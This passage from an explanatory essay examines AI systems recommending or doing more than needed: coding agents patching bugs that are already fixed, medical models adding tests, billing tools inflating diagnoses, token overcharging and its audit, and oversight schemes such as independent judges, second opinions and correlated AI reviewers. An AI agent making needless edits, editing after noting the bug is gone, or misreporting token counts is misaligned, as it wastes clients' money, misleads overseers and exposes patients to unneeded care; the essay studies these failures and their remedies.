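which means that *s* must be above 16.3/44.3, or about 37%. If half of 100 reports concern solved bugs, the instruction prevents 14 needless edits and causes about 8 missed repairs. If only 20 do, it prevents about 6 needless edits and causes 13 missed repairs. The threshold for Sonnet 4.6 is about 41%.

New bugs do not change this balance much, because the instruction did not reduce the share of them that the models fixed. In a realistic mixture, GPT-5.4 mini would need at least 58 reports of solved bugs for every 100 reports of partly solved ones.

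The relative severity of the two errors matters more. If a missed repair is three times as bad as a needless edit, the threshold rises from 37% to 64%. But the calculation also treats any edit to broken code as the right response, and most of these edits did not fix the bug. GPT-5.4 mini repaired 5.3% of the partly solved tasks with the report alone and 2.9% with the instruction. If only lost repairs count, and each is as bad as a needless edit, the threshold drops to about 8%. This figure is uncertain because the difference between 5.3% and 2.9% could be due to chance.

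Neither model could reliably tell working code from code with a bad patch. With the report alone, GPT-5.4 mini left broken code unchanged more often (77.3%) than working code (60.5%). The comparison is not exact, because the partly solved tasks were probably harder, but a model that diagnosed well would have left working code unchanged more often. The instruction made the model more reluctant to edit in both cases but did not improve its diagnosis.

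### What the training rewarded

Gloaguen and colleagues hypothesize that training causes action bias, but they did not test this by training a model on tasks where the right answer is to do nothing. Their results fit the hypothesis fairly well, since permission to abstain had a large effect and additional reasoning did not.

They also compare the habit to sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to agree with their users. On this view, the agent accepts the bug report's claim that something is broken. That could explain why many agents never checked, but it poorly explains why others acknowledged the bug was gone and edited the code anyway. A habit of producing patches explains those cases better.

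If training is the cause, developers could add bugs that have already been fixed to the training tasks, but they would also have to penalise needless edits, even harmless ones. The usual tests check whether the program works, so an agent that made a harmless edit to working code would score as well as one that left it alone. The tasks would also have to include patches that failed, or the model might learn to abstain whenever it sees a recent patch.

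### Medical advice that costs three times as much

Medical chatbots also tend to recommend more interventions than doctors do, although it is harder to tell how many of the extra ones are unnecessary. A chatbot that recommends a blood test neither draws the blood nor receives a fee, so any excess must have a cause other than a stake in the test.

Dvir Aran and colleagues measured the difference in an October 2026 study in *NEJM AI*. They gave AI models 200 anonymised notes from outpatient and emergency visits in the United States and asked each model for a care plan. Other models listed the orders in these plans and in the treating physicians' plans, and priced them at 2026 Medicare rates.

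TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) reports that 20 general-purpose models recommended care costing an average of $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the physicians. Individual models averaged from $209 to $599, so even the lowest average was more than twice the physicians'.

Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) attributes $105 of the $217 difference to tests and about as much to specialist referrals. Physicians had ordered no tests in two-thirds of the visits, and the models added some in 45–79% of those, depending on the model. They often suggested a standard set of blood tests. AI systems built for medicine were no more restrained.

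Aran and colleagues also told the models to be careful about cost, or to be extremely unwilling to spend money. Both instructions made the plans cheaper, but they still cost more than the physicians' plans.

These figures measure how much more the models recommended than the physicians did, not how much of the difference was unnecessary. Nearly a fifth of the AI plans matched clinical guidelines and included tests or other orders that the physician had left out, so physicians' omissions explain part of the difference. The rest cannot be assumed to be waste, because the study did not track patient outcomes.

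The physicians also had the advantage of having seen the patient, and may have ruled out an illness without recording how. A model that has only the written note has more reason to ask for a test. If the model only advises, the physician can ignore the request. Aran and colleagues warn that the full excess could reach patients if nobody who has seen them decides what to order.

The models' behaviour has been compared to defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests to protect themselves from lawsuits. Nobody can sue a model for missing a diagnosis, but it may have learned the habit from doctors who can be sued.

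### Cases with a published answer

A study in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, also from October 2026, found far fewer unnecessary recommendations. Israeli researchers tested six models on cases based on Choosing Wisely, a campaign in which medical societies list tests and treatments that doctors should usually avoid. According to Blizovsky's Hebrew article *Language Models Rarely Recommend Unnecessary Tests* (2026), they turned 15 recommendations into 225 scenarios. In some, the patient needed no intervention. In parallel scenarios, the researchers added details that justified a test or treatment, so they could measure both unnecessary recommendations and failures to recommend needed care.

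*AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026) reports that the models advised against unnecessary care in 94.6% of cases and against necessary care in 0.6%. Unlike the coding agents on FixedBench, these models could usually tell whether an intervention was needed.

The average was low, but rates were much higher in some cases. The models recommended needless electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) in 28.3% of responses about low-risk patients, and needless ultrasound scans in 42.8% of responses about small thyroid nodules found by accident. Doctors disagree about these cases too. Guy Laban, one of the researchers, warned that different chatbots could give conflicting advice on identical cases, with rates of needless testing ranging from below 10% to 80%.

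The two medical studies' results may differ because the models had different tasks. Each Israeli scenario centered on a published recommendation that was probably in the models' training data. Aran's models had to write a complete plan, which left more room for additions. A model may correctly identify a particular scan as useless and still add a routine blood test when nothing in the case rules it out.

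### Needless escalation in triage

Triage is deciding how urgently a patient needs care and what kind. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, on three triage decisions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to see a clinician in person, and whether they needed a test, scan or referral. Three physicians read each case and their majority vote set the correct answer, so the standard depends less on one doctor's omissions than the one in Aran's comparison.

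Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. This tendency often increased when Gourabathina and colleagues reworded the case, for example to make the patient sound more anxious or emotional. GPT-4o matched the majority on 91.7% of the original decisions, slightly more than the physicians' 90.5%, but its agreement fell by about 10 percentage points when the wording became more colourful.

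Rewording can accidentally change the medical facts, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. Qwen2.5-32B still lost about 16 points each on decisions about in-person visits and decisions about tests and referrals. GPT-4o lost 6 points on visits and less than 3 on tests and referrals.

The models sometimes recommended too little care. In decisions about home care, Qwen2.5-32B made fewer needless escalations than several other models, but some rewordings made it miss much more of the care that patients needed. DeepSeek-R1-32B often made both kinds of error in the other two decisions. An operator that made either model more cautious about recommending care could therefore leave more patients without necessary treatment.

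The scoring of the original cases favours the physicians because it compares each physician with a majority that includes her own vote. It also misses mistakes that most physicians share. If two of the three readers would send a healthy patient for a scan, a model that correctly advises against the scan is scored as withholding care.

### How a scoring rubric can encourage extra tests

Many medical rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer, specify what a good plan should contain. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) argues that such rubrics reward models for recommending too much. Leaving out an item lowers the score more than adding a test or referral does, and the model bears none of the cost of the tests it lists.

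A simple example shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose a plan earns one point for each test the patient needs and loses *c* points for each test he doesn't need. If a test has a probability *p* of being necessary, listing it raises the expected score when

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If needless tests carry no penalty, *c* is zero and the model should list every test that has any chance of being necessary. With a penalty of a quarter of a point, it should list only tests that are more than 20% likely to be necessary, and with a penalty of one point, only those that are more than 50% likely. A developer who trains or selects models by their scores on a rubric with no penalty would favour long lists, even without any intention of selling tests.

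This explains how a preference for more testing could arise, but Bergamaschi and colleagues did not test the explanation by training models under different rubrics. Their experiment shows how the choice of standard affects the apparent quality of a plan. Nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 fictional patients, then could revise them after reading recommendations from Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The share of plans that another Gemini model rated as adherent to guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70%, mainly because the physicians added things they had left out.

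The grader judged that the physicians had added an inappropriate test or treatment in only 4% of cases. By this standard, the AI mostly corrected undertreatment. But Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge that physicians usually write short plans, spread tests over several visits and limit tests that are unlikely to reveal much. The same test could count as additional spending in Aran's study and as a corrected omission here.

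The low initial score is also weak evidence about ordinary primary care, because more than half of the cases involved hospital or specialist medicine. In the specialist cases, adherence doubled from 30.2% to 60.4%. There was no comparison group that revised its plans without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from reviewing the plans a second time.

### Two clinics in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) covers 660 visits to two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker with a three-year diploma first saw the patient and drafted a care plan. A language model commented on the draft, and the health worker could revise it. So that the evaluation didn't rely entirely on written plans, a physician then examined the patient independently and provided the actual treatment. The physician later rated both versions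 of the health worker's plan without knowing which one the AI had influenced.

The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Health workers changed the prescriptions in 54% of their plans and the tests in 33%, and nearly always said the advice had helped. Academic physicians who read a sample of the written plans also preferred the revised versions. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment.

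The disagreement supports the concern about rubrics, since a plan can look better on paper without suiting the patient better. The model's recommendations were about as likely to move the health workers' tests and prescriptions away from the physician's choices as towards them. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their plans closer to the physician's, so their approval did little to filter out bad advice. The more highly trained physicians in the Gemini study seem to have been better at filtering it out.

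The on-site physicians could also have made omissions, so Abaluck and colleagues offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients whose symptoms made these conditions plausible. With the model's advice, health workers planned fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more such tests for the other two conditions. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three.

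Doctors often test to rule an illness out, so a negative result does not prove that a test was needless. Still, extra tests that find no more illness are better evidence of overtreatment than a higher bill is. The fall in negative malaria tests shows that the model did not recommend more of everything. Abaluck and colleagues wrote its instructions partly to discourage excessive testing, which may have limited the increase.

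## What deployed AI systems show so far

Companies that deploy AI systems rarely check whether customers needed each intervention, or what would have happened without the AI. Sales pages, billing records and news reports are therefore weaker evidence than a test like FixedBench, where the researchers knew the right answer in advance. But these sources do show how businesses with something to gain use AI in practice.

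### Software that reads dental X-rays

Pearl and Overjet sell dentists software that marks possible decay and other disease on X-rays. The AI supplies part of the diagnosis, and the practice that pays for the software performs the treatment and keeps the fee.

Both companies advertise better care and higher revenue. Pearl tells practices that its tools help them "catch 37% more disease and deliver 24% more care to patients in need". It also promises to raise a practice's monthly production, the value of the work it does, by $30,000. Overjet advertises $44,000 of additional care a month and patients accepting proposed treatments at least 25% more often. These figures don't show whether patients needed the additional work, because a practice earns as much from filling a healthy tooth as from filling a decayed one.

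In her 2026 book, *I Am Not a Robot*, former *Wall Street Journal* columnist Joanna Stern describes being advised to have dental treatment she may not have needed. *Dentists Are Using AI to Scare Patients Into Unnecessary Dental Work* (Landymore) reports that her dentist used Pearl's software, which showed a lot of plaque, and recommended four sessions of gum treatment that would cost thousands of dollars. Stern then asked several other dentists, who saw what the AI had marked but thought better care at home would be enough, and she never had the treatment.

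One patient's story can't show how often this happens. The first dentist might have recommended the same treatment without the software. Landymore's article includes no reply from that dentist or from Pearl.

People who worked in dental offices told Stern that their bosses could see the AI's readings and asked why a dentist had not drilled a tooth or sold a gum treatment. These accounts are second-hand, but the software would make such checks easy. Overjet lists "treatment acceptance tracking" among its features, and Pearl offers companies that own many practices a view of treatment opportunities across all of them. In the Swiss experiment, employed dentists seemed to overtreat less than practice owners, though the evidence was weak. An owner who can compare every finding with every bill could put employed dentists under the same financial pressure as owners.

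The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared both companies' software for use on X-rays, but even perfectly accurate software could still lead to needless treatment. The patient in the Swiss experiment had a spot of decay that accurate software would have marked, but the guidelines advised against filling it. To measure overtreatment, researchers would need dentists to plan treatment for the same patients with and without the software, and independent experts to judge which of the planned treatments were necessary.

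The software company has a stake too, even if it charges a flat subscription, because a practice is more likely to renew if the software brings in work. Bester and Dahm argued for separation on the assumption that the diagnoser and the treating expert do not share their gains. Here the treating expert chooses and pays for the diagnoser.

### Sicker patients or fuller records

American hospitals usually receive a fixed payment for each admission, which is higher if the patient has complications. A hospital can earn more for a birth, for example, if the mother's record includes anaemia from blood loss. AI can add such diagnoses in two steps. One program drafts notes from the doctor's conversation with the patient, and another searches the notes and laboratory results for conditions the hospital can bill for. If a diagnosis is false, the hospital has overcharged the insurer, but the patient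 has not received unnecessary treatment.

*AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026) reports a September 2026 estimate by the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, whose 31 member insurers cover more than 100 million people. The association estimated that more complex billing cost the insurers an additional $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023, or less than $5 per insured person a year. Secondary conditions accounted for $653 million of this. Among patients who had major bowel surgery, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55% between early 2023 and late 2025. The association argues that the patients were not sicker, because treatments such as blood transfusions for anaemia did not increase.

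Hospitals and their suppliers explain the increase differently. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published shortly before the estimate, argues that hospital patients really are sicker, because the population is ageing and simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics. The companies that make the billing tools say AI corrects years of incomplete records (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*).

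If treatment did not increase, that is evidence against patients being sicker, but earlier records may still have been incomplete. A hospital that had been leaving mild anaemia off its bills could start recording it without changing anyone's treatment. Someone has to read the patients' charts to tell whether a newly recorded diagnosis is false or had previously been left out.

*Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study for the same insurers, includes a small check of this kind. (The first author is David Wennberg, not the John Wennberg who studied Vermont's tonsillectomies.) The study used hospital bills from April 2022 to March 2025 to compare hospitals where anaemia diagnoses among maternity patients had risen by more than 30% with all the others.

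| Share of maternity admissions | Early 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia diagnosis, fast-rising hospitals | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Anaemia diagnosis, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion, fast-rising hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Transfusion, other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The hospitals where diagnoses rose fast started well below the others, so about half of their increase could be a correction of incomplete records. The other half took them above the rest. Transfusions are a crude test of whether the new diagnoses were real, because even the other hospitals gave only about one for every seven diagnoses. But in the hospitals with the fast increase, the rate fell from one transfusion per five diagnoses to one per ten, which suggests that they were adding much milder cases, or patients who did not have the condition.

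One insurer then audited maternity cases at a hospital system where the share of these diagnoses had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years. Fewer than 20% of the cases met the clinical criteria. This is the strongest evidence of overcharging in the dispute, but the insurer chose one of the most extreme systems in the country and stood to save money if the diagnoses were false.

The evidence that AI caused the increase is weaker. Wennberg and colleagues did not compare hospitals that used AI tools with hospitals that did not. They inferred AI's role from the timing and the kinds of diagnosis that increased. They also cite research showing that hospitals were already billing for more complex cases between 2012 and 2019. A better study would compare changes at hospitals that adopted the tools with changes over the same period at hospitals that had not yet adopted them, much as Chou and colleagues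 compared clinics in Taiwan.

Neither side claims certainty about every case. *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026) quotes Razia Hashmi, the insurers' head of clinical affairs, as saying there "may be an element of correct coding", though she considers inflated billing more likely. *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports the hospital association's reply that the September analysis "lacks the context needed to meaningfully assess" what the tools do.

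The hospital association also points out that when the government pays insurers, they profit from patients who look sicker. It cites a 2025 estimate by Medicare's advisory commission that inflated diagnoses contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to private Medicare plans. An insurer can therefore gain from a diagnosis in one part of its business and lose from the same diagnosis in another.

If the insurers are right about the hospitals, bills rose while treatment stayed much the same, which fits Dulleck and Kerschbamer's prediction that an expert who can charge more without doing more has no reason to perform needless work.

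### Whom a clinical tool serves

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, considers the fight over billing a minor issue. *Healthcare's Alignment Problem* (Wachter, 2026) argues that AI will affect costs mainly by influencing doctors' decisions, because these drive most of the $6 trillion the United States spends on health care each year. On this view, the main concern is whose interests the tool serves.

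Wachter's first example is a 45-year-old man who has had back pain for a week and has no signs of serious illness. Nearly every guideline advises against an MRI scan at this point, but a tool tuned to protect the hospital from lawsuits or to increase its revenue might recommend one anyway. A tool with a different owner could be biased toward less care. Wachter also describes a 58-year-old woman with obesity and early signs of diabetes, whose doctor thinks a weight-loss drug could change the course of her health. A tool tuned to save her insurer money might advise against the drug.

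The back pain case has a right answer, but Wachter argues that most clinical decisions have several defensible ones. He imagines an Alzheimer's drug that slows the disease by several months and costs $250,000 a year. A tool could always recommend the drug, or never recommend it, without making a medical mistake. This makes a stake harder to detect than on FixedBench, because no single recommendation would be clearly wrong. Researchers would have to run the same cases through tools with different owners and look for consistent differences in what they recommend.

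Wachter's patients are hypothetical, and he does not show that any company has tuned a tool in these ways. Kocher, Zhao and Duffy, in *Thinking About the Impact of AI on U.S. Health Care Costs*, also offer what they call a thought exercise. They argue that AI is more likely to raise spending than to slow it as long as doctors and hospitals earn a fee for each service. In the *NEJM AI* study, ordinary models recommended costlier care than physicians did, so a hospital could profit without tuning anything, just by leaving that tendency uncorrected.

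The effect of such a bias also depends on what the tool can do. Wachter consults a medical AI called OpenEvidence several times a day. It recommends tests and treatments, but it is not connected to his hospital's records, so he has to place every order himself. He expects the problem to grow when these tools are part of the record system and their recommendations become the default.

*Medical AI's cost-benefit dilemma* (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026) describes his remedy, which is for tools to give clinicians several options and explain the trade-offs of each. This would help most with choices like the Alzheimer's drug, where the disagreement is about values. It would help less if the tool left out the option of doing nothing, or if clinicians were as poor at filtering advice as the health workers in Nigeria.

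Owens and Bettelheim also report that patients with private Medicare plans are suing UnitedHealth for allegedly using an AI tool, nH Predict, instead of physicians to predict when nursing or rehabilitation care should end. The company denies that it used the tool in coverage decisions. Unlike the companies in WISeR, which earn a fee for each refusal, an insurer gains directly when it pays for less care.

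### Prescriptions without a visit

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI system can issue a patient's first prescription for acne. The state already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs, but a renewal follows an earlier decision to prescribe. Nolla's AI makes that decision itself, choosing from a short list of topical treatments.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of supervision. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

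Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month. A flat subscription gives Nolla no direct reason to prescribe, but patients who receive no prescription may cancel. Doctors in Johannesburg seemed to have the same worry about losing patients. The subscription price also doesn't show whether Nolla earns anything when a patient buys the drug. If it did, Nolla would be in a similar position to the Japanese doctors who sold the drugs they prescribed.

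The early reviews can rule out a high rate of needless prescriptions but not a low one. If physicians found none among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be about 3%, and if they found none among 500, about 0.6%. The weekly samples would reveal a problem much more slowly. If a physician checks ten prescriptions a week and 5% of all prescriptions are needless, about 60% of the weekly samples would contain no needless prescription.

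These figures are valid only if the physician recognizes every mistake. A reviewer who sees only what the AI recorded is much like an engineer who reads an agent's patch and its explanation. Checking only prescriptions would also miss patients whom the AI wrongly turned away.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) is a 12-month contract that states it is not an endorsement. It largely preserves patients' right to seek legal remedies if the technology physically harms them. This gives Nolla a reason to avoid dangerous prescriptions, but less reason to avoid a needless acne cream, which usually wastes only the patient's money and effort. The pilot is too new to show how often the AI prescribes creams that patients don't need.

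### What different prices reward

Companies that provide AI models usually charge by the *token*, a unit of text such as a word or part of a word. The provider counts the tokens, and the customer cannot check the count. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows how a provider could use this to overcharge. A model might write "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much.

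The paper proves that a provider has no reason to misreport how it split text into tokens only if the price of each token is proportional to its number of characters. Under that pricing, the charge for "Damascus" is the same however the provider divides it, because the word always has eight characters. The paper shows that providers have an incentive to cheat, but it doesn't show that any of them do.

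An outside auditor could also catch the cheating. In the method of Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, the auditor sends the provider a series of prompts. For each answer, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would normally use to write exactly that text, and subtracts this from the number reported. The difference is the excess, *E*. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by

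1 + *λ* · *E*

where *λ* is a small weight. With an honest provider, the excess averages zero. The auditor accuses the provider if the score passes 20, a threshold that keeps the risk of a false accusation below 5%. If *λ* is 0.01 and the provider adds five tokens to every answer, the score grows by about 5% each time and passes 20 after 62 answers. In the experiments, the method caught cheating within about 70 answers, though the auditor needs access to the model's internal probabilities.

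Both remedies address overcharging, but an operator can still profit when its agent writes a patch that nobody needed, because the extra tokens and characters are real. The auditor can calculate how many tokens a text should take, but can't determine whether the agent should have written it.

This incentive changes if the operator charges differently. Suppose a maintenance agent uses 20,000 tokens to investigate a bug report and close it with an explanation, or 200,000 to investigate it and write a patch. Running the model costs the operator $6 per million tokens. The table shows the operator's profit on one report under four invented price schemes.

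| What the customer pays | Agent closes the report | Agent writes a patch |
|---|---|---|
| $10 per million tokens | $0.08 | $0.80 |
| $2 per resolved case, where only a patch counts | −$0.12 | $0.80 |
| $2 per resolved case, where an explanation also counts | $1.88 | $0.80 |
| A flat monthly fee (not included in the profit) | −$0.12 | −$1.20 |

Charging by the token rewards the operator for patching. When the operator charges per resolved case, the incentive depends on what counts as resolved. If only a patch counts, the operator gains even more from patching than it does under the token price. If an explanation also counts, it gains from closing reports of real bugs with an explanation, unless customers can reopen them for free. A flat monthly fee, such as Sentry's, also favours doing less.

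None of these schemes has the equal markups that keep an expert honest in the standard model. The operator could equalize markups by charging its cost plus the same amount for every report. With a markup of $0.50, the customer would pay $0.62 for closing the report and $1.70 for a patch. The customer would then have to trust the operator's account of its costs.

The company that runs an agent often rents the model from another company, and their financial interests can conflict. An operator that charges a flat fee saves money when the agent does less, while a provider that charges by the token earns more when the agent does more. Because the provider also trains the model, its interest might influence how the agent behaves, and a customer who looks only at the operator's prices could miss this.

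### Agents that shop

OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse are personal agents that can recommend a product and also buy it. The operator gains nothing directly from a purchase if the user pays only a subscription, but if it also receives a commission from the seller, it earns more whenever its agent decides that the user needs something. Advertising could create a similar stake, particularly for Meta, which earns most of its revenue from advertisers.

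The tests of sponsored flights and books do not show that Dots or Muse has instructions to favour a sponsor. They also involved customers who had already decided to buy a flight or choose a book, whereas an agent that acts on its own initiative can influence whether the user buys anything.

Users can judge the result of many purchases, such as shoes. An extended warranty or a vitamin supplement is closer to a credence good, whose value is hard to judge even after buying it. Researchers could test a shopping agent by giving it requests from imaginary users who already own what they need and counting how often it advises them to buy nothing. They could also run the same requests with and without a commission to isolate the effect of the operator's stake.

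## Which separations could work for AI

A company that relies on an AI agent to maintain its software can guard against bias in the agent's judgement in at least five ways. It can use a judge paid by someone else, let the agent advise but not act, ask for a second opinion, review a random sample of finished work, or hold the operator to a duty of loyalty. Which one helps depends on whether the bias comes from the operator's revenue, a habit of acting that the model learned in training, or the agent's grading of its own work.

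| Arrangement | Operator's revenue | Habit learned in training | Agent grading its own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge paid by someone else | Takes the stake out of the judgement | Helps only if the judge lacks the habit | Ends it |
| AI that advises but cannot act | Leaves the stake if the operator also sells repairs | Leaves the habit, but a person can refuse | Leaves it unless the person investigates |
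| Second opinion | Helps if the second judge gains nothing | Helps if the two make different mistakes | Ends it |
| Later review of a random sample | Helps if the findings affect pay | Measures the habit, so developers can correct it | Adds an outside grade |
| Duty of loyalty | Obliges the operator to remove or contain the stake | Applies mainly once the operator knows of the habit | Has little effect |

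### A judge paid by someone else

The best test of this arrangement comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the outside auditors who measured their emissions. The auditors did not run the plants, so the two roles were already separate, but an auditor who reported high emissions could lose a customer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher.

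In the experiment, 233 of 473 plants moved to a new system, according to 3ie, an organisation that promotes evaluations of development programmes. The system assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies repeated some of the measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

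The experiment changed several things together, so it does not show how much the fixed fee would have achieved without the repeat measurements. The repeat measurements probably mattered, because a judge on a flat fee has little reason to look closely. Emissions are also easier to check than the need for a patch, because an inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again, while an engineer has to repeat the whole investigation.

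A software owner could pay a second company a fixed fee per bug report to decide whether the code needs a change, and send only the approved reports to the repair agent. This is worthwhile only if the needless work it prevents would have cost more than the extra diagnosis. The second company could save money by reading the repair agent's findings, but then it would repeat any mistakes in them. If it starts from the original report instead, the owner pays for two investigations.

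The arrangement fails if the party paying the judge has its own stake, as with the WISeR companies that earn a fee for each refusal. It also doesn't correct a habit that both companies' models learned in training.

### An AI that advises but cannot act

If an agent can only advise, a person has to agree before anything happens. This limits the harm a biased agent can do. But it does not make the advice less biased, and an operator that sells the repair still profits when the client accepts.

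The main drawback is the time it takes the person. If a company receives 600 bug reports a month and an engineer needs ten minutes to check each recommendation, the checking takes 100 hours a month. The engineer would be tempted to spend one minute on each and rely on how convincing the agent sounds.

However, the agent's tone is a poor guide to whether its advice is right. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 real patient cases, most with an X-ray or other image. Medical experts chose each case because it contained something likely to mislead an AI system, such as an alarming presentation that needed no treatment. The best systems passed 8 of the 32. The systems tended to recommend too much treatment, and they gave their wrong answers fluently, without expressing doubt. Because the experts chose hard cases, the failure rates are weak evidence about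 ordinary patients, but hard cases are where a person most needs a sign that the advice may be wrong.

The person's skill matters too, since the health workers in Nigeria were only slightly better than chance at telling the AI's good recommendations from its bad ones. An operator can make the task easier by having the agent stop before writing a patch and report what it observed, including whether it reproduced the bug. The engineer then decides whether there is a fault before seeing any finished repair.

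### A second opinion

Althabe, Belizan and colleagues (2004), in *Mandatory second opinion to reduce rates of unnecessary caesarean sections*, report a randomised trial in Latin American hospitals of a policy requiring a second doctor's opinion before a caesarean. They estimate that the policy would prevent 22 caesareans during labour per 1,000 deliveries, without harming mothers or babies.

A later review, *Maternity service organisational interventions that aim to reduce caesarean section*, reports that the caesarean rate fell by only 1.9 percentage points relative to matched hospitals without the second-opinion policy. All of the reduction was in unplanned operations. One possible reason is that the first doctor and the patient have already settled on a planned caesarean by the time a second doctor reviews it.

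The policy also needs a second doctor who is available and willing to object. London, summarising the trial for the Guttmacher Institute, reports that 87% of respondents thought the policy was feasible in public hospitals, but only 41% thought so for private ones. It may not be possible in hospitals with few senior doctors.

Second opinions from AI are cheaper and always available, but they can make the work worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote a program for each of 116 programming problems and another reviewed it. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return either the original program or a corrected one.

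| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's programs, it repaired 26 and broke 5. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's, it repaired 3 and broke 13. Claude's review raised the cost per problem from $0.19 to $0.44 and the time from 38.5 to 112.4 seconds. Claude alone did about as well for $0.23 per problem, so a client who can choose the better model may not need the review.

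These problems all required a program, so the experiment tests whether a reviewer can correct work, not whether it can tell that no work is needed. The reviewer also both judged the program and rewrote it. A reviewer that could only approve or reject programs would not have broken working ones, though it might have rejected some.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) finds that models wrongly fault correct code, and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse. A reviewer with this tendency will block some good repairs when it checks a maintenance agent's patches. If the operator instead asks it whether the original code has a bug, it may report one that doesn't exist and approve a needless repair.

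### Why two agents may amount to one judge

Two agents can share an operator, in which case the same owner collects the revenue whatever either recommends. They can also share a base model and therefore its tendencies. Even models from rival companies are trained on much of the same text and on similar coding tasks. Two agents with nothing else in common will still make the same mistake if one relies on the other's mistaken account of the case.

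Models from different companies share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected if they had picked at random. The overlap was greater between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing both agents with more accurate ones may therefore leave them with fewer mistakes but a larger share of them in common.

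Some of this overlap occurs because certain wrong answers are tempting to anyone, but the effect on a client is the same. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but a vote could not identify which one.

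Similarly, most of the systems in *ClinEdge* picked the same wrong option on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases. Their overall passes and failures matched only slightly more often than chance would predict (74% against 67%), partly because nearly every system fails on cases this hard.

Researchers sometimes express shared errors as a number of independent votes. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, their agreement carries about as much information as

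*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) · *ρ*)

independent judges. The correlation is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and took the majority view of 100 people as correct. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models like these could never raise the figure above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

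The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. When all nine members agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so agreement is evidence that they are right, but much weaker evidence than nine independent opinions should provide.

Other panels had similar figures. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and the 21 in *SynthAVE* (2026), which labelled products for online shops, were equivalent to about 2.6. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, only about a third lower.

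Using a different model as the reviewer can still help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that Claude had written. Two reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, and one review by Claude plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so part of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. A cheaper model from another company was no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work. The scores may also understate Claude's performance, because it wrote many of its reviews in English while the scoring program looked for Korean keywords.

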